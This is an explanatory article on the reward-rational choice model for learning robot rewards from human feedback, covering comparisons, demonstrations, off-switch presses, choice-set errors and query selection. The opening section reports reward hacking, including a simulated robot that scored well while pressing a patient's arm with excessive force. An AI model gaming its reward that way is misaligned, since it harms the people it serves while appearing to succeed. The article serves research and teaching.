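# New, combined and chosen types of feedback in the reward-rational choice paper of Jeon, Milli and Dragan

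## What model of human feedback does the paper use?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot infers what people want from how they behave. The robot represents this as a reward function, a rule that scores how good each course of robot behaviour is. It can then look for behaviour that scores well, either by planning ahead or by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single model for many kinds of human behaviour. The model can treat a demonstration, a shove on the robot's arm or a press of the off switch as a choice among options, made by a person who usually but not always picks the better one.

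The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand, but this often goes wrong in ways that don't show up in the scores. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package and pushing it gently to a target. They report that it kicked or threw the package whether its rewards came from human designers or from Eureka, a system in which a large language model drafts and revises reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated systems like Eureka, describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward, though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same researchers scripted two humanoids to hop facing backwards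 and to rock in place, and both earned about as much reward for walking or crawling as humanoids trained to do so.

A designer has to decide in advance how to trade speed against force in situations nobody has seen yet. Most people find it easier to watch a robot and object to what it does. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) give this as the appeal of learning rewards from feedback, because experts can convey what they want through judgements and interventions without a complete formal specification. But Lee and colleagues point out that learned reward models need curated data, run slowly in large simulations and are hard to fix when the robot misbehaves. Their remedy is to use a model to rewrite the reward code based on videos of the robot.

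Jeon, Milli and Dragan first posted their paper in February 2020 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Jeon and Milli are equal first authors. Jeon finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2025 and went to Tesla, according to Stanford's *Benjamin Van Roy* page, which lists Van Roy's students. Milli earned a doctorate at Berkeley with Dragan as one of two advisers and is a research scientist at Meta, according to the Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli* page. Dragan is an associate professor at Berkeley and directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's *Anca Dragan* profile.

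According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), reviewers at first worried that the paper was closer to a literature review with a tidy framework added. After the rebuttal, they agreed that the framework helps in comparing existing methods.

### Options, and what they stand for

Besides the reward function, the model has a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set, written $\mathcal{C}$, contains the options that the robot assumes the person had, whether the person saw them laid out or they were only implied. The grounding function, written $\psi$, maps each option to a robot trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that a robot goes through over a fixed time. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores only robot behaviour. A button press, for example, has no score until somebody decides which robot behaviour it stands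 for.

In a comparison, the robot shows a person two trajectories and the person picks one. The choice set is those two trajectories, and each stands for itself.

In a demonstration, the person guides the robot through the task without being given a list of options. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every trajectory the robot could have followed, so the demonstration becomes a choice of one trajectory over all the others. Later work often divides the demonstration into smaller choices. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same framework but treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at each state, and judge each action by the long-run reward it leads to.

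For the off switch, the person's options are "off" and doing nothing. The idea that pressing the switch is evidence about what the person wants comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot proposes a single action and a person either lets it happen or switches the robot off. Jeon and colleagues extend this from a single action to a trajectory. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot is already on. "Off" stands for the same trajectory up to the present moment, followed by the robot standing still for the remaining time.

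Some options stand for many trajectories. "Avoid the rug" fits every trajectory that stays off the rug, so the grounding maps it to a probability distribution over those trajectories, and the model uses their average reward.

### The choice rule

Given a reward function $r$, the model assigns this probability to the person choosing option $c^*$:

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

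The person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option.

Only differences between rewards affect the choice probabilities, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

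Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of their model from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They model this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many probability distributions fit that description, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. That distribution is the Boltzmann rule, with a smaller shortfall corresponding to a larger β.

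*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the rule as the most common model of human feedback in reward learning, and sensibly justifies it by noting that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

If people split evenly between two options, the rule implies that the options are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, objects that the difference may be large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Xing therefore lets β vary between questions with the person's attention, and shows that choices alone cannot distinguish low attention from a small difference in reward. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models, Xing found that the margins between models do not add up around loops (A against B, B against C, C against A), by more than chance would produce. No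 single reward score can reproduce such data. Uneven attention would explain the pattern, but so would voters who care about different things in different match-ups.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make a related argument that a fixed β treats cognitive bias as random noise, even though biased errors all lean the same way. They use a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to be biased, and lower β for the suspect ones. On two datasets of questions that invite biased answers, language models trained this way were less likely to prefer the biased answer, even when three quarters of the simulated labels favoured it. This only partly solves the problem, because lowering β gives a biased judgement less weight without correcting for the direction of the bias.

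### From a choice to a belief about the reward

The choice rule runs from reward to behaviour. The robot has the opposite problem, because it sees the behaviour and wants the reward. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{P(c^* \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c^* \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability that the robot gave to reward function $r$ beforehand. The result, the posterior, is its probability after seeing the choice. Reward functions that made the choice likely gain, and those that made it surprising lose. (When the candidates form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.)

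This calculation is simple arithmetic for a few candidate rewards, but it is usually infeasible in realistic problems because the robot would have to sum over every possible reward function and, for each one, over every option the person might have taken. Baur and colleagues credit Jeon, Milli and Dragan with the unifying view but say that it does not by itself give a method that scales. Their own method trains neural networks to approximate the calculation.

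There is a simpler version for a person who never errs. As β goes to infinity, a choice tells the robot that the chosen option was at least as good as every other one, and the robot can strike out any reward function that disagrees. What remains is the feasible set:

$$\{\, r : r(\psi(c^*)) \ge r(\psi(c)) \ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{C} \,\}$$

Each new choice adds constraints, so the set of possible reward functions can only shrink. Larian and colleagues rely on this limit to treat comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops the same way, as inequalities between trajectories. But a single mistake by the person can rule out the true reward function, and later feedback cannot restore it.

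### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a robot is about to cross lava to reach a goal, and a person holds the off switch. The robot considers two possible reward functions. Continuing is worth −2 under reward A, where lava is bad, and +1 under reward B, where lava is harmless. Halting is worth 0 under both. The robot initially thinks A and B are equally likely, and it assumes β = 1.

If A is true, the person presses "off" with probability

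$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

and if B is true, with probability

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

The person presses the switch, which raises the robot's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. Leaving the switch alone would have lowered it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 0.14, so doing nothing would have been stronger evidence in this example.

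All of this leans on β, as the same calculation with other values shows (the figures are rounded):

| β | P("off") under A | P("off") under B | Belief in A after "off" | Belief in A after no press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the error-free limit, one press rules out B, because halting was the worse option under B. The table also lends some support to Xing's objection. If the person cannot see the lava from where they stand, their inaction carries no information and belief in A should stay at 0.50, but a robot that assumes β = 1 will lower it to 0.14 and walk on with some confidence.

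The numbers also show why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted robots to be unsure of their objective. At even odds, going straight ahead is worth −0.5 on average, and the robot could get 0 by halting on its own. If it leaves the decision to the person, it can expect about +0.25, because the person will usually stop it when lava is bad and usually let it pass when lava is harmless. So the robot does best by keeping the switch in working order. (Readers who go back to that paper should note that its β runs the other way, with zero for a perfectly rational person. At β = 1 the two conventions agree.)

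In this grounding, "off" and doing nothing share the same past, so if a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps, whatever the robot has already done cancels out. The chance of a press then depends only on what would come next. Baur and colleagues instead model the chance of a stop at each moment as growing with the accumulated gap between the actions the robot took and the best ones available. Their model fits a supervisor who stops a robot after watching it make mistakes for a minute, while the model from Jeon and colleagues fits one who stops it on seeing that it is about to enter lava.

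Jeon and colleagues also suggest using the model to design types of feedback that nobody has yet tried, such as a hypothetical "credit assignment" type in which a person picks out the best segment of a trajectory. They combine several pieces of feedback into a single belief about the reward, which also lets a robot choose which type to ask for next. Finally, when a person presses "off" but could have corrected the robot instead, they treat that decision as a choice in its own right, which they call meta-choice.

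## How can a kind of behaviour not used before become evidence about reward?

Jeon and colleagues give a method for learning about reward from a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet used as evidence. The designer lists the options the person implicitly chose from, decides which robot behaviour each option stands for, and applies the choice rule. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, as before.

The main difficulty is choosing the options and the grounding. Suppose a person can press +1 or −1 after watching a robot. People tend to reward and punish a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues do not treat the number as the reward itself. They let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do. A −1 then means that the expected behaviour was better, so the robot needs some idea of what the person expected.

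The recipe also works when people aren't trying to tell the robot anything. Suppose a robot arrives in a place where a paved path and a carpet both lead to the goal, and the carpet is pristine. The options are the states people could have left the place in, and each one stands for the past human behaviour that would have produced it. The pristine carpet is then evidence that people took care to walk around it.

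### Picking the best segment

Jeon and colleagues demonstrate the recipe on credit assignment feedback. The robot shows a trajectory of $T$ steps, and the person picks the segment of $k$ consecutive steps with the highest reward. The choice set contains all $T-k+1$ segments of that length, and each segment stands for itself.

For example, suppose a robot carries a cup to a table in six steps, and $k = 2$. Under reward A, what matters is setting the cup down gently, which the robot does at step four and which is worth 2. Under reward B, what matters is a firm grip at step one, worth 1. All other steps are worth nothing. With β = 1 and even odds beforehand, the five possible picks have these effects:

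| Steps in segment | Worth under A | Worth under B | P(pick) under A | P(pick) under B | Belief in A after pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 4–5 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 5–6 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The person picks the third segment with probability $e^2/(3+2e^2) \approx 0.42$ under A and $1/(4+e) \approx 0.15$ under B, so seeing that pick raises belief in A from 0.5 to 0.74.

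The pick ranks the segments but doesn't show whether the best one is good. Since only differences between rewards matter, lowering the reward of every step by 5 would leave the probabilities in the table unchanged. The person may have liked steps three and four, or may have disliked the whole performance and found those steps the least bad. For the same reason, the robot can't learn from these picks whether to hurry. A designer could fix this by adding the option "none of it" and treating it as two steps of standing still.

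Overlapping segments cause another problem. In *LESS is More* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice rule is sensitive to near-duplicates. If a person can go left or right and both are equally good, the rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. Neighbouring segments are also near-duplicates. Under A, the person picks a segment containing step four with probability 0.83, because two segments contain it. If the robot had earned the same reward of 2 at step one instead, only one segment would contain that step, and the probability of picking it would be 0.65. Someone who points at the moment they liked would probably not behave so differently in the two cases.

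People also probably don't judge a segment only by the reward inside it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, predicts people's preferences between segments better than summed reward does. A person who cares about a gentle landing might pick steps two and three because the robot lined the cup up perfectly, and that pick would count as evidence against A in the table.

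### Did the recipe reveal anything new?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper objected that its formalism revealed no new method, whereas the best formalisms work like a periodic table and reveal one when things are laid out properly. After reading the response to the reviews, the reviewer wrote that its new experiments and analyses had dealt with the objection, and recommended acceptance. Another reviewer asked what researchers could now do that they couldn't before, and suspected that the field had developed separate methods because each was more efficient for its own kind of input.

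Credit assignment is a fairly weak answer to the periodic-table objection, because similar feedback already existed. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method by Cui and Niekum in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person divides it into good and bad segments. Meta-choice, the other new source in the reward-rational choice paper, is a better candidate for a source found through the formalism.

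Later systems collect judgements about parts of a trajectory, but the ones described here ask for labels or marks rather than a single best segment. For the largest, described in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had people watch recordings of agents following instructions in a simulated 3D house and mark moments of progress or regression. The team gathered about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. It had found whole episodes too different to compare with one another, so it treated each mark as a comparison within one episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the episode as it stood after the mark to how it stood before. This fits the recipe well, and it avoids the "least bad" problem because a rater can mark a moment as a step backwards. Agents trained with both the resulting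 reward model and imitation of people succeeded more often than agents trained by imitation alone, and reached over 90% of the human success rate.

In recent robotics projects, people label stretches of video. In *FLORA* (2026), annotators mark the start and end of each action and grade it as a success, normal, suboptimal or a failure. *Grana* (2026) compared ways of collecting such labels, using 12 annotators and 100 trajectories. Marking windows of good or bad action took 1.4 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for numerical scores, and reviewers accepted 90% of the windows but 76% of the scores. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators label text in a similar way, highlighting the parts of a language model's answer they liked in green and the parts they disliked in red. Later work has kept the practical idea behind credit assignment,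 that people can point to the part that matters, more than its exact form.

### Three models of a stop

The recipe doesn't specify which options the person had, and different assumptions about them can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a robot plans to step onto bare floor, then a rug, then a puddle, and a person stops it just after it steps onto the rug. Either stepping onto the rug reduces the reward by 2 and the puddle is harmless, or the reverse. Standing still is always possible and doesn't change the reward.

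In the off-or-continue model from Jeon and colleagues, only what comes next matters, so the stop points towards the puddle.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume instead that the person sees the planned trajectory $\xi$ and chooses the best moment to end it. The options are all the stopping times, and each stands for the trajectory up to that point:

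$$P(t \mid \xi, r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:t})\big)}{\sum_{k=0}^{T}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_{0:k})\big)}$$

Here the person could also have stopped the robot before it reached the rug. They didn't, which suggests they had no objection to the rug and makes it more likely that they objected to the puddle.

The accumulated-mistakes model from Baur and colleagues has no choice set. If no stop has come earlier, the chance of one at step $\tau$ is:

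$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the long-run value the robot gave up at step $t$ by not taking the best action. A larger $\lambda$ means a less forgiving person, and a $\rho$ below 1 makes old mistakes count for less. In this model, the person never stops a robot that has made no mistakes. If the rug were harmless, the robot would have made none so far, so the person must have been objecting to the rug.

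With β, λ and ρ all equal to 1 and even odds beforehand, the results are:

| Model | P(this stop) if the rug is bad | P(this stop) if the puddle is bad | Belief that the puddle is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off or continue (Jeon and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Any stopping time (Ghosal and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Accumulated mistakes (Baur and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row makes sense only for a supervisor who can't see the puddle coming.

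The modelling decision also affects how useful stops appear to be. Larian and colleagues, who use the off-or-continue version, found that five stops narrowed down the reward less than five demonstrations, comparisons or corrections did. In their error-free setting, each stop gives one inequality. Under Ghosal and colleagues' model, a stop during a 20-step plan would give 20, one for each other time the person could have stopped the robot. Stops may therefore appear weak partly because of the choice set.

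### Ratings

Jeon and colleagues don't argue that their formalism applies to every type of feedback, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for an example that doesn't fit. Ratings are nearly such an example. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) describe six types of feedback, including ratings, in the formalism's terms. When a person rates a trajectory from 1 to 10, the options are the possible ratings, and each one stands for the trajectory being rated, so all ten have the same reward. The choice rule then gives each a probability of 0.1 whatever the reward function is, and the robot learns nothing from the rating.

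Metz and colleagues get around this by adding a constraint from outside the choice rule, which is that a trajectory's reward must equal its rating. In practice, they train a neural network by regression, penalising the squared difference between the rating and the network's predicted total reward. This makes ratings informative, but it also means that moving from 2 to 3 represents the same difference in reward as moving from 9 to 10.

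Baur and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. They assume that the person forms a noisy impression of the trajectory's reward, and that cutpoints divide the possible impressions into one range for each rating. The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced. With three ratings and cutpoints at −1 and 1, a trajectory with reward 0 gets the top rating with probability 0.27, and one with reward 2 gets it with probability 0.73.

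One could keep the recipe by changing the grounding instead, so that each rating stands for a typical trajectory of that quality, much as −1 stands for the behaviour the person expected. The robot would then need a model of which trajectories the person has in mind when they say "seven", which seems harder to get than estimates of a few cutpoints.

### When the robot has the options wrong

When the options are only implied, the robot may assume the wrong ones. Jeon and colleagues call this "a major concern with reward learning". In the cup example, suppose the person looked up late, saw only the last three segments, and picked steps three and four. The robot's belief in A should then rise only to 0.58, but it will rise to 0.74 if the robot assumes the person considered all five segments.

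Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. If the expensive pack was the only option they considered, the purchase carries no information about their preferences.

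To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person giving demonstrations in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different one. Regret here is the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. Each mean comes from 24 cases:

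| Was the best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Too large | 0.228 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to how well it did. The mean of 2.059 is due in large part to a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad one, which is the worst option in the set the robot assumed the person was choosing from. In one case the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

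A proof by Freedman and colleagues explains why the means in the top two rows are near zero. Expected regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same feedback from either choice set and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Every case in which the mistake hurts is then matched by one, with the sets swapped, in which it helps by the same amount. Real mistakes are probably less balanced, since people overlook options for reasons that recur, such as dull packaging.

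Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the disasters less likely. But an assumed set that is too large causes the peanut mistake, and also the mistake in a fifth grid. The simulated person in that grid considered only routes that end at the goal, and so never considered a better route that avoided the lava altogether. Regret was 0.666, about three times the average for mistakes of that kind. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that the robot could check its assumptions with the person. In the supermarket, that would mean asking whether they had seen the cheaper pack.

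## How are several kinds of feedback combined, and which should a robot ask for next?

People will often give a robot more than one kind of feedback. Engineers might demonstrate a task during training, and the robot's owner might later correct its movements or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues combine such evidence by multiplication. Each piece of feedback keeps its own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. The probability of seeing all $n$ pieces under a reward function $r$ is the product of their separate probabilities:

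$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Bayes' rule turns this product into a posterior, as it did for a single choice. The order in which the feedback arrives does not affect the posterior.

In the lava example, a press of "off" raised the robot's belief in reward A, under which lava is bad, from 0.5 to 0.77. Suppose the same person then compares the lava path with a detour that is worth +1 under both rewards, and prefers the detour. Under A, the detour is better by 3, so the person picks it with probability 0.95. Under B, the two are equally good and the probability is 0.5. Belief in A rises again:

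$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.95}{0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.27 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ determine how much each piece of feedback counts, so nobody has to decide separately how many comparisons a button press is worth. If β is zero for the button, for example, the press has no effect on the calculation.

Multiplying is only correct if the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent, meaning that once the reward function is fixed, knowing one piece doesn't help predict the next. Shared mistakes break this assumption. Suppose the lava is a harmless stage prop, but the person believes it is real and presses "off" each of the five times the robot approaches it. Multiplying counts the presses as five separate judgements and raises belief in A from 0.5 to 0.997. But all five come from one mistake, so together they should count about as much as a single press.

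Jeon and colleagues consider the assumption natural when the robot or its designers choose the type of feedback, as in a training session that moves from demonstrations to comparisons. The assumption fails when people choose the type themselves, because their choice is also evidence.

### Three kinds of feedback for one robot arm

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot arm moving near a table and a person. The arm's reward function weighs the efficiency of the motion against the arm's distances from the table and the person. They consider 1,371 candidate sets of weights and use the error-free version of the model, so each piece of feedback simply rules out candidates.

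The designer starts with a proxy reward, a reward function that produces good behaviour in two training scenes but may fail elsewhere. The options are the reward functions the designer could have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it produces in those scenes. The robot therefore keeps every candidate that would lead to equally good behaviour there. Many candidates remain, and they produce different behaviour in two new scenes, where some move the arm too close to the person.

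Next, the robot shows a trajectory that wastes motion by staying close to the table, and the person supplies a better one. The robot keeps the candidates under which the improved trajectory costs no more than the original. Finally, the person compares two trajectories and picks the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance to the table. Again the robot keeps only the candidates under which the chosen trajectory costs no more than the other. All the candidates that are left produce the right motion in all four scenes. (Readers who check the appendix will find these inequalities the other way round, as they would be for a reward instead of a cost.)

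The robot still doesn't know the exact weights, but it no longer needs to in these scenes. No human subjects took part; the researchers fixed the true weights and worked out what a person with those weights could have answered. They didn't try three pieces of feedback of the same type, so the example shows how combining types works but doesn't show that it works better than using just one type.

### Choosing the next question

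Because all feedback feeds into one belief, a robot can compare quite different questions on one scale. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{r,\,c}\left[\log \frac{P_i(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P_i(c \mid r')\, b(r')}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the robot's current belief and $c$ is the answer to a question of type $i$. The fraction compares the answer's probability under one reward function with the overall probability the robot gave it. The expectation averages over the reward functions and answers the robot considers possible. If every reward function predicts the same answers, the fraction is always 1 and the gain is zero. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and learning for certain which of two equally likely reward functions is true gives a gain of 1 bit.

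If A and B are equally likely and β = 1, the robot expects to learn 0.30 bits by setting off towards the lava and seeing whether the person presses "off", and 0.21 bits by asking the person to compare the detour with the lava path. It should therefore test the switch. But if the person is less reliable with the switch, with a β of 0.5, that test yields only 0.09 bits, and the robot should ask for the comparison instead.

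The rule is greedy, meaning that the robot plans only one question ahead. It could pass over a question that is uninformative by itself but would make the next one very informative.

Jeon and colleagues simulated eight 25-by-25 grids to see what such a robot would ask for. The reward of a cell depended on its colour. The robot asked 10 questions in four of the grids, and the researchers kept the other four for testing. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Because the simulated person never erred, the robot used the size of the feasible set instead of the formula above, and chose the question it expected to leave the fewest candidates.

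Demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later. A robot that could use both ended with a smaller feasible set and lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions to reach that point than one that used only comparisons. The designers of two earlier systems, one for Atari games and one for robot motion planning, had set this order by hand, and Jeon and colleagues take the new result as support for that choice.

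Demonstrations' early lead makes sense if the person never errs. A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most 1 bit, and ten comparisons can cut the candidates to about a thousandth at best. A demonstration has as many possible answers as there are trajectories, so it can give more information. But it shows only the best route, so further demonstrations add nothing once the remaining candidates all have the same best routes. A comparison of two inferior trajectories can still separate candidates that rank them differently.

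The scoring also slightly favored demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues scored a demonstration by the number of candidates it would leave on average, but a comparison by the number it would leave after the less helpful answer. If they had used the same standard for both, the robot might have switched to comparisons sooner.

### When people make mistakes

Ghosal and colleagues computed the information gain of the best available demonstration, comparison and stop in 10-by-10 grids, assuming that the person was equally reliable at all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person rarely erred (high β), but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person erred often (low β).

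Jeon, Milli and Dragan use a small constructed example to explain why a comparison can reveal more than a demonstration when the person is careless. In the example, a few options reveal a lot about the reward and many more reveal little. A careless demonstrator will usually end up with one of the many, whereas a comparison can leave those out and offer two revealing options. But the robot has to guess which aspect of the reward to ask about, and a person who doesn't care about that aspect will answer at random. In the version they plotted, demonstrations overtook comparisons when β rose above about 1.

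The advice to begin with demonstrations is limited because it came from a simulation without errors. Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm may be much better at judging its movements than at producing them.

A robot that chooses its own questions also needs to know how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β did the most harm. The lava example shows why. Suppose A is true, the robot starts at even odds, and the person picks the lava path over the detour by mistake. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 lowers its belief in A to 0.46, and one that assumes β = 1 lowers it to 0.09. One that assumes β = 5 lowers it to less than one in a million, which later feedback would take a long time to undo.

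Jeon, Milli and Dragan also offer a proof that a low estimate of β is harmless when the person never errs. They argue that the true reward function then still explains the feedback at least as well as any other. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim isn't true in general. A false reward function can explain a choice better than the true one if it makes the chosen option win by a wider margin. Their simulations still support the advice to guess low when in doubt. A β that was too low did little damage to the robot's behaviour, although it made the estimated reward values less accurate.

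Measuring β is better still. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known reward function, asking for feedback that fits it, and finding the β that best explains the answers. In simulations, fitting β helped even when the person had some systematic biases. When the simulated person was both short-sighted and too impressed by single high rewards, normalised regret was 0.37 with a default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the robot knew the exact biases. Fitting didn't help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen.

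Seven people then gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard, with slippery controls and a piece that kept sliding at six steps a second if the player did nothing. People could take as long as they liked over a comparison. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02), made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), and helped most when the robot chose between the two (p = 0.0001). These results favour fitting β, but the researchers built in the contrast between easy and hard feedback, and the 35 trials came from only seven people. Participants could also read the reward function off the screen. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's owner can't easily adopt somebody else's preferences for a calibration session.

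### What an answer costs

Information gain doesn't account for how much work the person has to do. One NeurIPS reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper called this a limitation of the framework, noting that people find driving easier to demonstrate and flying a helicopter easier to judge. A second reviewer agreed that the final version should address this effort. In that version, Jeon and colleagues write that adding effort to the formula is straightforward, but they don't do so in their experiments. Ghosal and colleagues also leave it out.

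If watching the robot approach the lava takes a minute and answering the comparison takes 20 seconds, the switch yields 0.30 bits a minute and the comparison 0.63, which reverses the earlier choice. This arithmetic is simple, but putting a number on effort is harder because effort differs between people and tasks and includes fatigue and annoyance as well as time.

Measuring benefit by information gain also has a problem, because information about the reward is useful only if it can change what the robot does. In the lava example, the detour has a reward of +1 whether or not lava is bad, and the lava path never has a higher reward, so the robot should take the detour in any case. Both questions have a positive information gain, but neither is worth asking unless the robot will later meet lava it can't go around.

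### Does combining help?

Metz and colleagues tested a simple way to combine feedback. They simulated six types, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained an agent using the average of the six models' predictions as its reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this agent did as well as one trained with the best single type. But in Walker2d, a simulated walker, it did no better than one trained with a typical single type, and sometimes did worse.

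When reward models are averaged, a poor one has as much influence as a good one, whereas in the product, feedback that fits every reward function equally well has no influence. Early trials in HalfCheetah suggest that this mattered. Corrections gave the worst results there, and every pair of feedback types without them did better than either type alone. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to models with more uncertain predictions, but warn that the uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated.

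Baur and colleagues stay closer to the original proposal. They infer one posterior from simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops by adding the log probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The assumed noise in each type of feedback, such as its β, determines how much that type counts.

The paper's maps of the learned rewards show why combining types of feedback could help. Demonstrations determine the reward along the expert's route but leave it uncertain elsewhere on the grid. Comparisons cover more of the grid but can lead the robot to overvalue places it often passes through. Ratings identify the goal, and stops identify the areas to avoid.

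They then trained an agent on each learned reward and scored it by the true one, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an agent trained on the true reward. In their main test, adding a type also meant adding its feedback, so the agent with all four types had more data as well as more variety. They therefore ran a second test in which every combination shared the same total, 64 pieces of feedback on the grids. The scores on the three grids were:

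| Grid | Main test: best single type | Main test: all four | Equal total: best single type | Equal total: best pair | Equal total: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |

Four types of feedback combined beat the best single type on every grid when the combination had more data. One good type beat all four on two grids and practically tied on the third when the total amount of data was the same. A pair of types did best on every grid, though only narrowly on the trap grid. Many of these averages have standard errors of 10 points or more, so the gap between one type and all four could be chance on the sparse-reward grid, but it is too large to be chance on the trap grid.

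The full mixture's losses are odd, because an automated search chose how to divide the total among the types and could have given almost everything to the best one. The search probably missed the best split because having more types meant more settings to tune. A robot's designers would face the same difficulty, without a true reward to check against.

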